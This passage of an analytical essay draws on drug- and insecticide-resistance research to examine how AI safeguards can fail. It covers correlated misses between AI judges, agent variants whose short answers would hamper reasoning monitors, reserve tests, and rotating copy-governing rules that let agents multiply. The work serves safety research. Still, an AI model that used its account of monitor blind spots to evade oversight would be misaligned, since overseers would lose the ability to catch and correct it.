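The calculation also fails under cross-resistance, where a single change gives resistance to several drugs. Suppose one cell in a billion carries a mutation that defeats both drugs. This mutation is 100 times rarer than either of the others, but the expected number of cells with it is still 1, and the chance that at least one exists is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, the shared mutation would have to be rarer than one in 100 billion. Adding a third drug that the same mutation defeats would not lower the chance. The title of a paper on a mathematical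 model of leukaemia, *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy*, suggests a similar limit.

A single cross-resistant cell doesn't guarantee failure. In the simulations of *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, a few such cells sometimes died out by chance, while about 100 of them brought the tumour back. In another cancer model, from *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, combining two drugs usually worked better than giving them one after the other, except when cross-resistance was strong.

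Two independent drugs can also be too few. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* models infections of ten billion bacteria, with mutation probabilities from one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. At the highest probability, about 100,000 cells would resist any given drug and about one would resist two, even without cross-resistance.

### Tuberculosis and HIV

The best evidence for combination therapy comes from tuberculosis. In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) began a trial that compared the new drug streptomycin with bed rest alone. Crofton (2004), one of the doctors involved, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that 4 of 55 patients on streptomycin died in the first six months, compared with 15 of 52 on bed rest. In the next six months the deaths were nearly equal, at 8 and 9. Patients on the drug had begun to deteriorate as their bacteria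 became resistant.

Some tuberculosis bacteria were already resistant before treatment began. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes sputum samples in which the resistant share rose from 1 in 88,750 before treatment to 1 in 367 after five weeks, roughly a 240-fold increase.

The MRC's next trial gave one group streptomycin, another para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), and a third both. After 120 days, streptomycin resistance had appeared in 70% of cases treated with streptomycin alone but in at most 9% of those treated with both drugs. A further trial compared doses of PAS. Patients did well enough on 5 grams a day, but 41% of them developed streptomycin resistance, compared with 7% on 20 grams. So a second drug can help the patient at a dose too low to prevent resistance to the first.

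British doctors were using the combination routinely by the end of 1951, according to *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), a history of tuberculosis treatment. Two years later the MRC advised them never to treat the disease with only one drug. By then they had a third drug, isoniazid, which had also led to resistance in 70% of cases when doctors used it alone.

The formula shows why a third drug was useful. Severe tuberculosis involves between 100 million and ten billion bacteria, and Kerantzas and Jacobs assume that one in 100,000 resists any given drug. With two drugs, the expected number of bacteria resistant to both is between 0.01 and 1, which is uncomfortably high in the worst cases. With three drugs, the expected number resistant to all three is at most 0.00001. The third drug also left two that worked for a patient whose strain already resisted one. Relapse rates fell as low as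 4% in patients who took all three for one to two years.

Crofton's team in Edinburgh later cured every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs. The team traced failures elsewhere to drug resistance, caused by poor prescribing or by patients who didn't take their drugs as instructed. A patient who is prescribed several drugs but takes only one is in effect getting single-drug treatment.

Tuberculosis is unusually well suited to this strategy. *Can We Prevent Antimicrobial Resistance by Using Antimicrobials Better?* explains that the bacterium becomes resistant through mutations in its own chromosome and lives apart from other species in the body. Many other bacteria exchange plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry several resistance genes. A cell that receives such a plasmid becomes resistant to several drugs at once, so multiplying the probabilities of resistance to each drug greatly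 understates the risk.

Doctors have treated HIV with combinations of three drugs since the mid-1990s, for much the same reason. The virus needs several mutations to resist the whole combination, as Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024) note in *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*. But this protection can weaken. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from oncology* that resistance to the standard first-choice HIV drugs has risen sharply and caused treatment failures in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. If someone catches a strain that already resists one of the three drugs, only two are effectively working from the start of treatment.

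### When more drugs did not help

Combinations have a much weaker record against bacteria in general. Siedentop and colleagues pooled 29 trials, with 5,054 patients, that compared more antibiotics with fewer. Their main measure was the odds ratio for new resistance, where a value below 1 favours more drugs. It was 1.23 overall (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.25), so more drugs might have helped or harmed. More drugs clearly helped against the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* (0.14). Against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, patients on more drugs had higher odds of new resistance (3.42), although the confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 11.43.

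These trials were mostly small and old, and only nine of the 42 that Siedentop and colleagues reviewed had explicitly defined resistance as an outcome. The results may be mixed partly because an extra drug protects the original one but also gives bacteria another drug to become resistant to. When Siedentop and colleagues counted only resistance to drugs that both groups took, the odds ratio fell to 0.39.

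Cross-resistance is another likely reason, since one mechanism can help a bacterium survive several antibiotics. *Mechanisms of antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacilli* reports that adding an aminoglycoside antibiotic to an effective beta-lactam doesn't prevent beta-lactam resistance in *P. aeruginosa*.

Farmers have the same problem with crops that produce insecticidal toxins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Some varieties make two toxins, which delays resistance if no single mechanism defeats both. In *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, Afzal, Ijaz and colleagues (2024) consider cross-resistance between the toxins Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab unlikely because the two bind to different sites in the insect's gut. But they also list a Cry2Ab-resistant strain of the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, that is also very highly resistant to Cry1Ac. If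 two defences work differently, there is good reason to expect them to fail independently, but no guarantee that they will.

### What are N and u for an AI system?

For AI, N is the number of variants whose differences arose separately and can be inherited, so identical running copies count as one variant. u is the chance that a new variant can get past a particular safeguard and pass that ability on.

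N is much smaller in current experiments than in a bacterial infection. The simulated market started with only 20 agents. But u could be far larger than in bacteria, and nobody has measured it. Suppose developers produce 10,000 variants, and each of two safeguards lets through one in 1,000. About ten variants will get past the first safeguard, and about ten will get past the second. If the two abilities arise independently, the expected number of variants that get past both is 0.01. But if one variant in 10,000 has a single trait that defeats both, the expected number is 1, and the chance of at least one is again 63%.

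Such shared traits may be more common in AI than in bacteria, because rewording a prompt or retraining a model can change behaviour on many tasks at once. For example, the shorter answers that evolved in the simulated market would also leave less evidence for every safeguard that reads an agent's reasoning, even though nothing had selected for secrecy.

Developers would also get more benefit from combining safeguards if they applied them all before copying any variant. They often test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. If they build the next generation from every variant that passes the test, lineages that can evade the test multiply before monitoring can catch them, just as bacteria that survive one drug can multiply before the patient takes a second.

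### Do AI safeguards fail together?

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much that worth depends on whether the layers fail together. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

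Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The test included 560 harmful actions that the safeguards were supposed to block.

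| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from the same company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge therefore cut the misses only by about half, when independence would have cut them by nine tenths. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

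n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the pair was equivalent to 1.3 independent layers. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about 2. Pairing judges from different companies worked little or no better than pairing judges from the same company.

The rules missed 53% of a set of actions in cloud computing and other areas they weren't written for. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two failed independently. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because the estimates were too imprecise to establish it.

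The judges may share a flaw, or some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise. Yang could not separate the two explanations, and hard cases accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, but either way selection favours variants that get past both judges.

Language models also share errors on tasks other than safety checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

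A vote is a poor guide to layered safeguards, though, since one layer is enough to block an action. A fairer comparison is how often every model was wrong, which was on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 models were each wrong 30% of the time and erred independently, they would all be wrong on only about one question in 70 million. Some of the 1.6% may be flawed questions, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

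More varied models share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 703 pairs of models by how much structure their raw text had in common. They scored shared mistakes on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the overlap in errors, but wouldn't remove it. Better models may also increase the overlap, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong.

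Training methods can also fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. One widely used technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Another uses ratings from an AI, and a third has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All five conditions that could defeat the first technique could also defeat the other two. One is that judging an answer is no easier than producing it. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it identifies specific weaknesses that a developer could test for.

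### When everyone uses the same safeguard

The layers discussed so far all protect one system, but a similar problem arises when many organisations rely on the same safeguard. Farmers call a field planted with a single crop a monoculture. Security researchers use the same word for many computers that run the same software, so that an attack that works on one works on all.

Cotton farming shows how strong resistance can become. Afzal and colleagues report that Bt varieties cover 79% to 95% of the cotton area in Australia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States. A moth that can survive the toxin in one field can therefore feed in most of the others. In Pakistan, it took 580 times the usual concentration of the Bt toxin Cry1Ac to kill half of the insects in one population of cotton bollworm.

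Suppose 1,000 companies screen AI agents, and a new variant has a 1% chance of getting past any given filter. If the companies use different filters that fail independently, the variant can enter about ten of them. If they all use the same filter, it can enter either all 1,000 or none, which also averages ten. But the choice of filters greatly affects how well the variant can spread. If each copy tries 20 companies before somebody removes it, a copy facing varied filters leaves 0.2 new copies on average and the lineage dies out, while a copy that can beat a shared filter leaves 20.

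However, variety makes it more likely that the variant will get in somewhere. With 1,000 independent filters this is almost certain, whereas the shared filter has a 99% chance of keeping it out everywhere. So a single good filter is better than variety against a harm that needs to succeed only once, though variety is better when the harm has to spread. A shared filter is also easier to repair, because one update protects everyone who uses it.

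Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that have no publicly stated connection but gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

### What to measure before multiplying

Developers can safely multiply miss rates only after they have tested the whole stack on the same harmful cases and counted how often all the layers miss the same case. The layers' individual scores are a poor substitute for that count. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

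They also have to decide what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often referred harmful actions to a human reviewer. The judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if a reviewer is available and stops the action.

Testing whether two safeguards fail independently takes many cases. If each misses 1% of harmful cases and their failures are independent, both will miss the same case 0.01% of the time. A developer who sees no joint misses would need about 30,000 harmful cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for each type of fault, because two systems may fail independently on one type and together on another. This multiplies the number of cases needed. More effective safeguards are harder to test this way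 because they fail less often. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a filter that blocked 96% of attacks failed too rarely to show whether its failures coincided with those of other safeguards.

Even a large test of this kind uses a fixed set of cases, whereas selection keeps producing new ones. Insect laboratories test more directly, by breeding insects for resistance to one toxin over many generations and then exposing them to another. AI developers could do the same in an isolated environment by repeatedly copying the variants that get past one safeguard and then testing their descendants against the second. If the second safeguard misses those descendants no more often than it misses other harmful variants, multiplying the two miss rates is reasonable for variants of that kind. Without such evidence, a developer can assume only that the stack misses no more than its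 best layer does alone. For Yang's two judges, that limit is 10.5%, almost ten times the multiplied figure.

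## Should safeguards be rationed, rotated or replaced?

A developer with several safeguards doesn't have to use all of them all the time. Doctors reserve some antibiotics for patients who have no other option, and some hospitals have switched between drugs on a schedule. Both policies are meant to make existing drugs last, and whether they work depends on what happens to resistant bacteria while a drug is out of use. When a drug fails anyway, doctors need a new one.

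### Why doctors hold some drugs back

WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025) sorts antibiotics into three groups, partly by how readily their use leads to resistance. Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, treat many common infections and carry a lower risk of resistance. Watch drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, carry a higher risk, and WHO recommends them for fewer conditions. Reserve drugs, such as colistin, are a last resort against life-threatening infections that resist several other drugs.

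*WHO definitions for reserve antibiotics* (Zanichelli, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2025) reports that WHO had classified 268 antibiotics by 2025. Thirty are Reserve drugs, and ten of those are also on WHO's list of essential medicines. In 2024 UN members agreed that by 2030 Access drugs should make up 70% of the antibiotics people take.

Holding a drug back should keep resistance to it rare, because a drug favours resistant bacteria only where people use it. The drug should then still work for patients who have no other option. But restriction protects a drug only partly, because using a different drug can select for a mechanism that defeats both. Zanichelli and colleagues note that colistin resistance has risen steadily in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, in China and Europe. They also cite a study suggesting that colistin use may produce resistance to cefiderocol,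 a newer Reserve drug.

Rationing is also hard to apply at the bedside. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and there is little good evidence on when suspected resistance justifies a Reserve drug. In poorer countries, a Watch drug such as vancomycin may be the strongest a hospital has, and many doctors therefore lack the choice of drugs that rationing depends on.

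### Does resistance disappear when use falls?

Rationing would be worth much more if it could restore drugs that already work badly. It might, because resistance often has a fitness cost, meaning that resistant bacteria reproduce more slowly than others when the drug is absent. If a resistant cell leaves 1 − c descendants for each one that a susceptible cell leaves, then without the drug

odds of resistance after t generations = starting odds × (1 − c)ᵗ

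The odds halve in about 69 generations if c is 1%, and in about 6,900 if c is 0.01%. If c is zero, they never halve. Countries that have cut the use of a drug have had very different results.

| Place and drug | Change in use | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, macrolides | Down 43% from 1991 to 1992 | Down from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996 |
| China, colistin in animal feed | Withdrawn in 2017 | Down from 19% to 5% |
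| Kronoberg County, Sweden, trimethoprim | Down 85% from 2004 to 2006 | Little change |
| United Kingdom, sulfonamides | Down from about 3 million prescriptions in 1991 to 77,000 in 1999 | Still high in 2004 |

*The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) reports the Finnish figures. The study tested more than 39,000 samples of group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes throat and skin infections, after national guidelines had asked doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides. The odds of resistance halved in four years, a fall of about 17% a year. At that rate, resistance would have taken another twelve years to fall to 1%. The odds of penicillin resistance at Hammersmith Hospital had risen tenfold in about two years. The bacteria and drugs were different, but the contrast suggests that a drug can favour resistant bacteria much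 more strongly than their reduced fitness disfavours them. The Finnish study also had no comparison country, so other changes in the bacteria may have contributed to the fall.

China's result is striking because the figures come from *E. coli* sampled from people and the environment as well as pigs, even though the withdrawal applied only to animal feed.

In Kronoberg, doctors cut trimethoprim, a common drug for urinary infections, far more sharply than the Finns had cut macrolides, and kept use low for two years. Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, call the effect on resistance marginal, while *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* reports a slight rise in resistance. One reason is that resistance put the bacteria at little disadvantage.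 According to One Health Trust's (2010) summary of the main study, the researchers could detect no disadvantage.

The other reason is that the resistant bacteria usually resisted other drugs too. Brolund and colleagues found that 78% of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted ampicillin, so every course of ampicillin still favoured them over susceptible bacteria. About a quarter resisted nalidixic acid, a relative of ciprofloxacin. Ciprofloxacin was one of the drugs doctors prescribed more often in place of trimethoprim, so the switch probably strengthened another selection pressure on some of the same bacteria.

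Nobody knows exactly why sulfonamide resistance persisted in Britain. *Drug resistance reversal* suggests that resistance may not have made the bacteria less fit, that the resistance genes may have been linked to others that were still useful, or that continued use in animals may have sustained it. The same review reports that quinolone prescriptions fell in 16 European countries and that resistance in *E. coli* fell in 15 of them. Cutting use can work, but the size of the cut doesn't reliably predict the result. Two of the deepest cuts in medicine did almost nothing to reduce resistance, while a moderate one in Finland halved it.

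### How resistance becomes cheap

Bacteria can also lose the fitness disadvantage that came with resistance and remain resistant. A mutation that protects a bacterium from a drug often damages some useful part of the cell. A second mutation elsewhere in the genome, called a compensatory mutation, can then repair the damage without removing the protection. *Antibiotic resistance and its cost* describes an experiment in which resistance made *Salmonella* much less able to cause disease. Further mutations restored that ability, and the bacteria stayed resistant.

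A cell can undo resistance exactly only by reversing one particular mutation, but mutations in many places may compensate for the damage that resistance causes. If 20 different mutations would compensate, one would reverse the resistance, and all were equally likely, a compensatory mutation would arise first 20 times out of 21. After that, losing the resistance brings little benefit, so a drug may not regain its effectiveness when doctors stop using it.

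Resistant bacteria sometimes lose their resistance instead of compensating for the way it slows their growth. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* followed *E. coli* strains with several resistance mutations as they grew without antibiotics. Resistance frequently declined within 480 generations, by an amount that depended on the drug. The practical lesson is to cut use early, before bacteria have had many generations to compensate.

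### A safety test kept in reserve

The nearest AI counterpart of a Reserve drug is a safety test that developers keep out of training and use rarely. Optimising models against a detector can select for behaviour that the detector misses. Running a test and recording the result doesn't select for anything by itself, so developers need to ration the test's influence on which variants they train further, copy or release.

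A reserve test can show whether the routine test still works. In the earlier example, two harmful variants slipped through a test with a perfect pass rate. If a reserve test flagged them, the developer would learn that the perfect score was misleading, which matters more than catching the two variants.

Repeated use gradually removes this advantage. A reserve test might miss one faulty model in 20. If every model in a line shares a serious fault, testing one of them carries a 5% chance of a false pass. If the developer keeps adjusting and retesting the model until something passes, the chance of a false pass within 20 attempts is 64%, assuming that the misses are independent. After a failure, looking for the cause or returning to an earlier version is safer than trying to make the model pass next time. Developers could also monitor use, as WHO does, by recording each time a test's result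 decided which models survived.

A reserve test can also stop working before anyone uses it. If it relies on the same signs as the routine test, variants that the routine test has missed will tend to pass it too, just as cross-resistance can make a Reserve drug ineffective.

Suspending a test that variants have come to evade would make it effective again only if evasion puts them at a disadvantage while the test is not in use. The same is true of drugs and resistance. In the simulated market, short answers would have hampered a monitor of the agents' reasoning, but they also saved money, so switching off such a monitor for a while would not have brought long answers back. Even where evasion is a disadvantage, later training could remove that disadvantage, as compensatory mutations do in drug resistance.

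AI developers can save a copy of a model before they start selecting and go back to it if a test stops working, whereas a hospital can't replace the bacteria on its wards with those of ten years ago. A saved copy helps only where developers control the other copies, so it suits breeder scenarios but does little in ecosystem scenarios.

### Rotating drugs and insecticides

Rotation means changing drugs before resistance to any one of them becomes common, in the hope that resistance to each drug will decline while the others are in use. With rotation, unlike combination therapy, a bacterium has to survive only one drug at a time.

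For rotation to work, resistance to a drug must fall quickly while the drug is out of use. Suppose a hospital uses three drugs in turn, for six weeks each, and the odds of resistance to a drug double while it is in use. The odds must then fall by 29% in each of the next two six-week periods to return to their starting level, because 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 is about 1. In Finland, the odds of macrolide resistance fell by 17% in a whole year, although doctors there were still prescribing macrolides, at a lower rate than before.

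The best clinical evidence comes from *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018). Eight intensive care units in five European countries tried two ways of varying the preferred drug for suspected infections. Under cycling, the whole unit preferred one group of drugs for six weeks and then moved to the next. Under mixing, the preference changed with each new course of treatment. Every unit used each strategy for nine months, in random order, with a month between them. Once a month, staff swabbed every patient for resistant bacteria.

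The share of patients carrying resistant bacteria was 23% under cycling and 22% under mixing. After adjustment for other differences, the rate under mixing was 1.04 times the rate under cycling (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.29). Deaths in intensive care didn't differ either. The trial compared cycling only with mixing, so it can't show whether either is better than leaving prescribing alone. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. All three groups of drugs were beta-lactams, relatives of penicillin, so some resistant bacteria could probably survive more than one of them.

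The same team later looked at individual patients in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022). They found that 7.3% of patients acquired resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. The difference was not statistically significant, and doctors took fewer samples during mixing, so they may have missed some cases. If there is a real difference, it probably favours mixing.

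Cycling had looked better in earlier studies, possibly because of their design. *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization* pooled the available trials. Where hospitals tried cycling after their usual practice, resistance seemed to fall by about 27%. In the one study that tried cycling before mixing, mixing did better. Whichever policy came later looked better, perhaps because hospitals were improving hygiene at the same time. Two multicentre studies that assigned the order at random found no difference.

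Rotation has a better record against some insects. *Insights from agriculture for the management of insecticide resistance in disease vectors* (Sternberg and Thomas, 2017) describes a West African programme against river blindness, which black flies spread. After a single insecticide began to fail, the programme rotated a bacterial insecticide with five chemicals from three classes. The fly larvae live in fast-flowing rivers, which washed each product away before the next treatment. Few programmes have so many different products or a habitat that clears between treatments.

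The programme also fixed its schedule in advance. Sternberg and Thomas report that preset rotations generally do better than switching in response to resistance, because monitoring tends to detect resistance too late. To be useful, monitoring has to detect resistant insects when they make up 1% of the population or less. Even with a perfect test, a sample needs about 300 insects for a 95% chance of including a resistant one when 1% are resistant. Sternberg and Thomas suggest using monitoring to choose which insecticides belong in a rotation, but not to decide when to change them.

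A preset schedule would suit AI safeguards for the same reason. A developer who waits for a safeguard to fail visibly gives the variants that evade it time to multiply. Announcing the schedule does no harm if the variants can't plan. But rotation can lower the share of evading variants only if they do worse than other variants while the safeguard they evade is out of use. If they do equally well, their share stops rising but doesn't fall.

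### When resistance to one drug creates a weakness to another

Rotation would work much better if resistance to one drug made bacteria easier to kill with the next, because the bacteria that survived the first drug would be the most vulnerable to the second. This does happen, and biologists call it collateral sensitivity.

However, populations evolving under the same drug can take different routes to resistance, and only some routes create the weakness, as Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how often the weakness appears.

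Switching drugs can fail even when bacteria that survive the first drug will probably be more sensitive to the second. Suppose 1,000 bacteria have survived drug A, and 900 of them have become more sensitive to drug B while 100 have become less sensitive. If drug B kills 99.9% of the more sensitive group and half of the less sensitive group, about one of the former and 50 of the latter survive. The less sensitive bacteria have gone from a tenth of the population to nearly all of it.

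Resistance to one drug can also make bacteria less susceptible to another. In *The effect of antibiotic selection on collateral effects and evolvability*, James, Reesaul and colleagues (2024) grew ten trimethoprim-resistant variants from three *E. coli* strains that had infected patients. The resistance did not affect the bacteria's susceptibility to fosfomycin, but it made them less susceptible to nitrofurantoin. Doctors in Kronoberg had prescribed more nitrofurantoin when they gave up trimethoprim, although the resistance there came mostly from acquired genes rather than from the kind of mutation that James and colleagues studied.

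Researchers have used computers to search for the best order for giving drugs, revising the choice as the population evolves. Parks and colleagues caution that most demonstrations are theoretical, computational or limited to microbes, and that clinical use is still rare.

The simulated market suggests how collateral sensitivity might appear in AI. The short answers that would have made the agents' reasoning harder to monitor were mostly wrong, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught most of the agents that gave them. A developer could look for such pairs of safeguards with the breeding test described earlier, by checking whether the second safeguard catches the descendants more often than it catches other harmful variants. As with drugs, the developer would have to repeat the test with many separate lineages and examine the exceptions most closely.

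### Two safe rules that fail in alternation

Rotating two safeguards can also be worse than using either one alone. Cadotte gives a mathematical example with two classes of agent, for example agents on two computing platforms, and two rules that govern copying. Under rule A, each agent on platform 2 leaves two copies on platform 1, and agents on platform 1 leave none. Rule B does the reverse. Parents don't survive into the next generation.

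If the operator keeps either rule in place, the population dies out within two generations. Under rule A, the agents on platform 2 leave copies on platform 1, where copying is blocked. But if the operator switches to rule B as those copies arrive, they can copy themselves, and each leaves two copies on platform 2. When the operator switches back to rule A, the new copies can copy themselves too. The table starts with ten agents, all on platform 2.

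| Generation | Rule A every time | Rule B every time | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

In matrix form, with platform 1 in the first row and column, rule A is (0 2; 0 0) and rule B is (0 0; 2 0), where a semicolon separates the rows. Each matrix squared is zero, so either rule used alone ends the population. But B multiplied by A is (0 0; 0 4), so agents that start on platform 2 quadruple every two generations, or double every generation.

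The example is artificial because the rules must change in step with the generations. In an intensive care unit, bacteria pass through many generations in each six-week cycle, so this exact failure is unlikely there. But the failure can also occur when the rules are leaky, so that blocked routes let a few copies through. In one case Cadotte considers, each blocked route lets through an average of one copy for every ten agents. Each rule alone then cuts the population by about 45% a generation in the long run, yet alternating them still slightly more than doubles it.

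One remedy is to switch more slowly. If the operator keeps each leaky rule for at least two generations, the population may double just after a switch, but Cadotte proves that it shrinks by at least 19% a generation in the long run.

Another approach is to find a measure of the population that every rule reduces. Suppose each agent on platform 1 has weight v₁ and each agent on platform 2 has weight v₂. Rule A replaces one agent on platform 2 with two on platform 1, so the total weight falls only if 2v₁ < v₂. Under Rule B, it falls only if 2v₂ < v₁. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so this measure can't guarantee a decline here. Where suitable weights exist, the population declines whatever the order of the rules. Developers could check for such weights before rotating safeguards, provided they can estimate how many copies each class of agent leaves under each rule.

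### Why new antibiotics are scarce

If safeguards eventually fail, somebody has to keep replacing them. If a new safeguard arrives every T years and each one works for L years, the average number in working order is L / T. If safeguards last ten years and a new one arrives every five, two are working on average. If a new one arrives every twenty years, the average is one half, and half of the time there is no working safeguard. Rationing and rotation are meant to raise L, and research is meant to lower T.

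For antibiotics, T has grown. Researchers found many of the main classes between the 1940s and the 1960s, often in soil microbes, but later searches kept finding known substances. A new drug is also less useful if existing resistance also works against it. WHO therefore judges new antibiotics by whether they avoid cross-resistance, belong to a new chemical class, act on a new target or work in a new way. Zanichelli and colleagues report that vaborbactam, which doctors give with an older antibiotic, is the only agent since 2017 that has both met at least one of these criteria and joined the essential medicines list.

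The other problem is that the cost of research can be hard to recover. Sternberg and Thomas describe this for insecticides. Farming is an $8 billion market that keeps producing new chemicals, but products against disease-carrying insects bring in only $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year, so health programmes mostly reuse farm chemicals.

Rationing a new antibiotic keeps it effective for longer, but it also discourages companies from developing the next one unless somebody pays for the drug to be held in reserve. Patients usually take antibiotics for only days, which already limits sales, and doctors hold back the most valuable new ones. If a drug cost $1 billion to develop and earned $1,000 a course, the company would need to sell a million courses to recover that cost. At 20,000 courses a year, that would take 50 years, far longer than a patent lasts.

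AI safeguards avoid part of this problem because a developer can change a filter in a day and install it everywhere at once, without years of clinical trials. Speed matters because the variants multiply during a repair. If harmful copies double daily, they increase eightfold in a three-day repair and 1,024-fold in a ten-day one. But a quick repair that blocks only the latest variant may last only until the next one appears, so a shorter T can come with a shorter L.

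### Defences that keep adapting

Some researchers want AI defences that renew themselves, as the immune system does. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called "Resistant and Resilient AI", in which resistance is an AI system's ability to withstand known threats and resilience is its ability to recover from new ones. In medicine, resistance means almost the opposite: the threat's ability to withstand treatment.

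One design has a fast model that responds to danger in real time and a slow one that checks and reasons more carefully. A "safety wind tunnel" attacks the system in simulation, and a varied outside environment exposes it to realistic situations. The fast model gradually takes on what the slow one learns. New kinds of attack that appear in simulation or in use go into the training process.

The argument for lasting safety is a mathematical induction. The system starts within a verified safety margin, and every upgrade has to bring it back within that margin, so it stays safe after any number of upgrades. If the system crosses a red line anyway, a procedure called reset-and-recover halts it, redefines the margin and rebuilds a verified version from trusted parts.

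The induction depends on the reliability of the check at each step. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of staying within the margin, the chance that 100 in a row all do so is 37%. Reset-and-recover could rescue a system that fails, but only if somebody notices the failure. It is doubtful that anyone would notice the particular faults that selection favours, because the wind tunnel helps to shape the system and is therefore a routine test. The design would need a reserve test outside the loop to show whether the wind tunnel still detects the faults it should.

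The comparison with immunity is also weaker than it looks, because immune defences evolved over many generations in which large numbers of animals died of infection. Sun and colleagues accept that advanced AI must avoid such irreversible failures. They also distinguish their method from evolutionary algorithms, because they want to improve one lasting system rather than discard unsafe ones. That may help a system defend itself, but it doesn't control harmful variants that other people run. A defence that changes with every new attack also changes the rules very often, and Cadotte's two safe rules failed under that condition.

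*R2AI* is a position paper that argues for this design but doesn't test it. Its most useful proposal is probably to shorten the time between finding a failure and recovering from it, which would help against any threat that multiplies. A more worrying proposal is that AI systems should form their own goals, under continual supervision, to keep their behaviour consistent in new situations. This would introduce a system with goals to defend against variants that have none, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a system becomes most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the power to act and its own goals.

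## Is it better to remove every variant or to leave harmless competitors in place?

Doctors and developers have to decide how hard to use a safeguard as well as when to use it. Removing every variant within reach prevents those variants from becoming resistant, but it can also remove competitors that were keeping more dangerous variants rare.

### The case for hitting hard

The older medical rule is to kill everything quickly. The German physician Paul Ehrlich advised doctors to "hit hard", and Fleming told them that if they used penicillin they should use enough. *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of resistance to cancer drugs, traces the same rule in cancer medicine to a 1964 hypothesis that treatment succeeds only if it kills every cancer cell.

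Shrinking the population quickly leaves fewer bacteria to produce resistant mutants. A high dose can also kill bacteria that are only slightly resistant, before further mutations make them highly resistant.

Read, Day and Huijben (2011) accept both points in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy*, but object that heavy treatment also gives the greatest possible advantage to any strain that already resists the drug. They think such strains often exist before treatment starts. A malaria patient carries about a trillion parasites by then, enough for every possible single mutation to have occurred. Across the quarter of a billion cases each year, at least 10²⁰ parasites could encounter a new drug.

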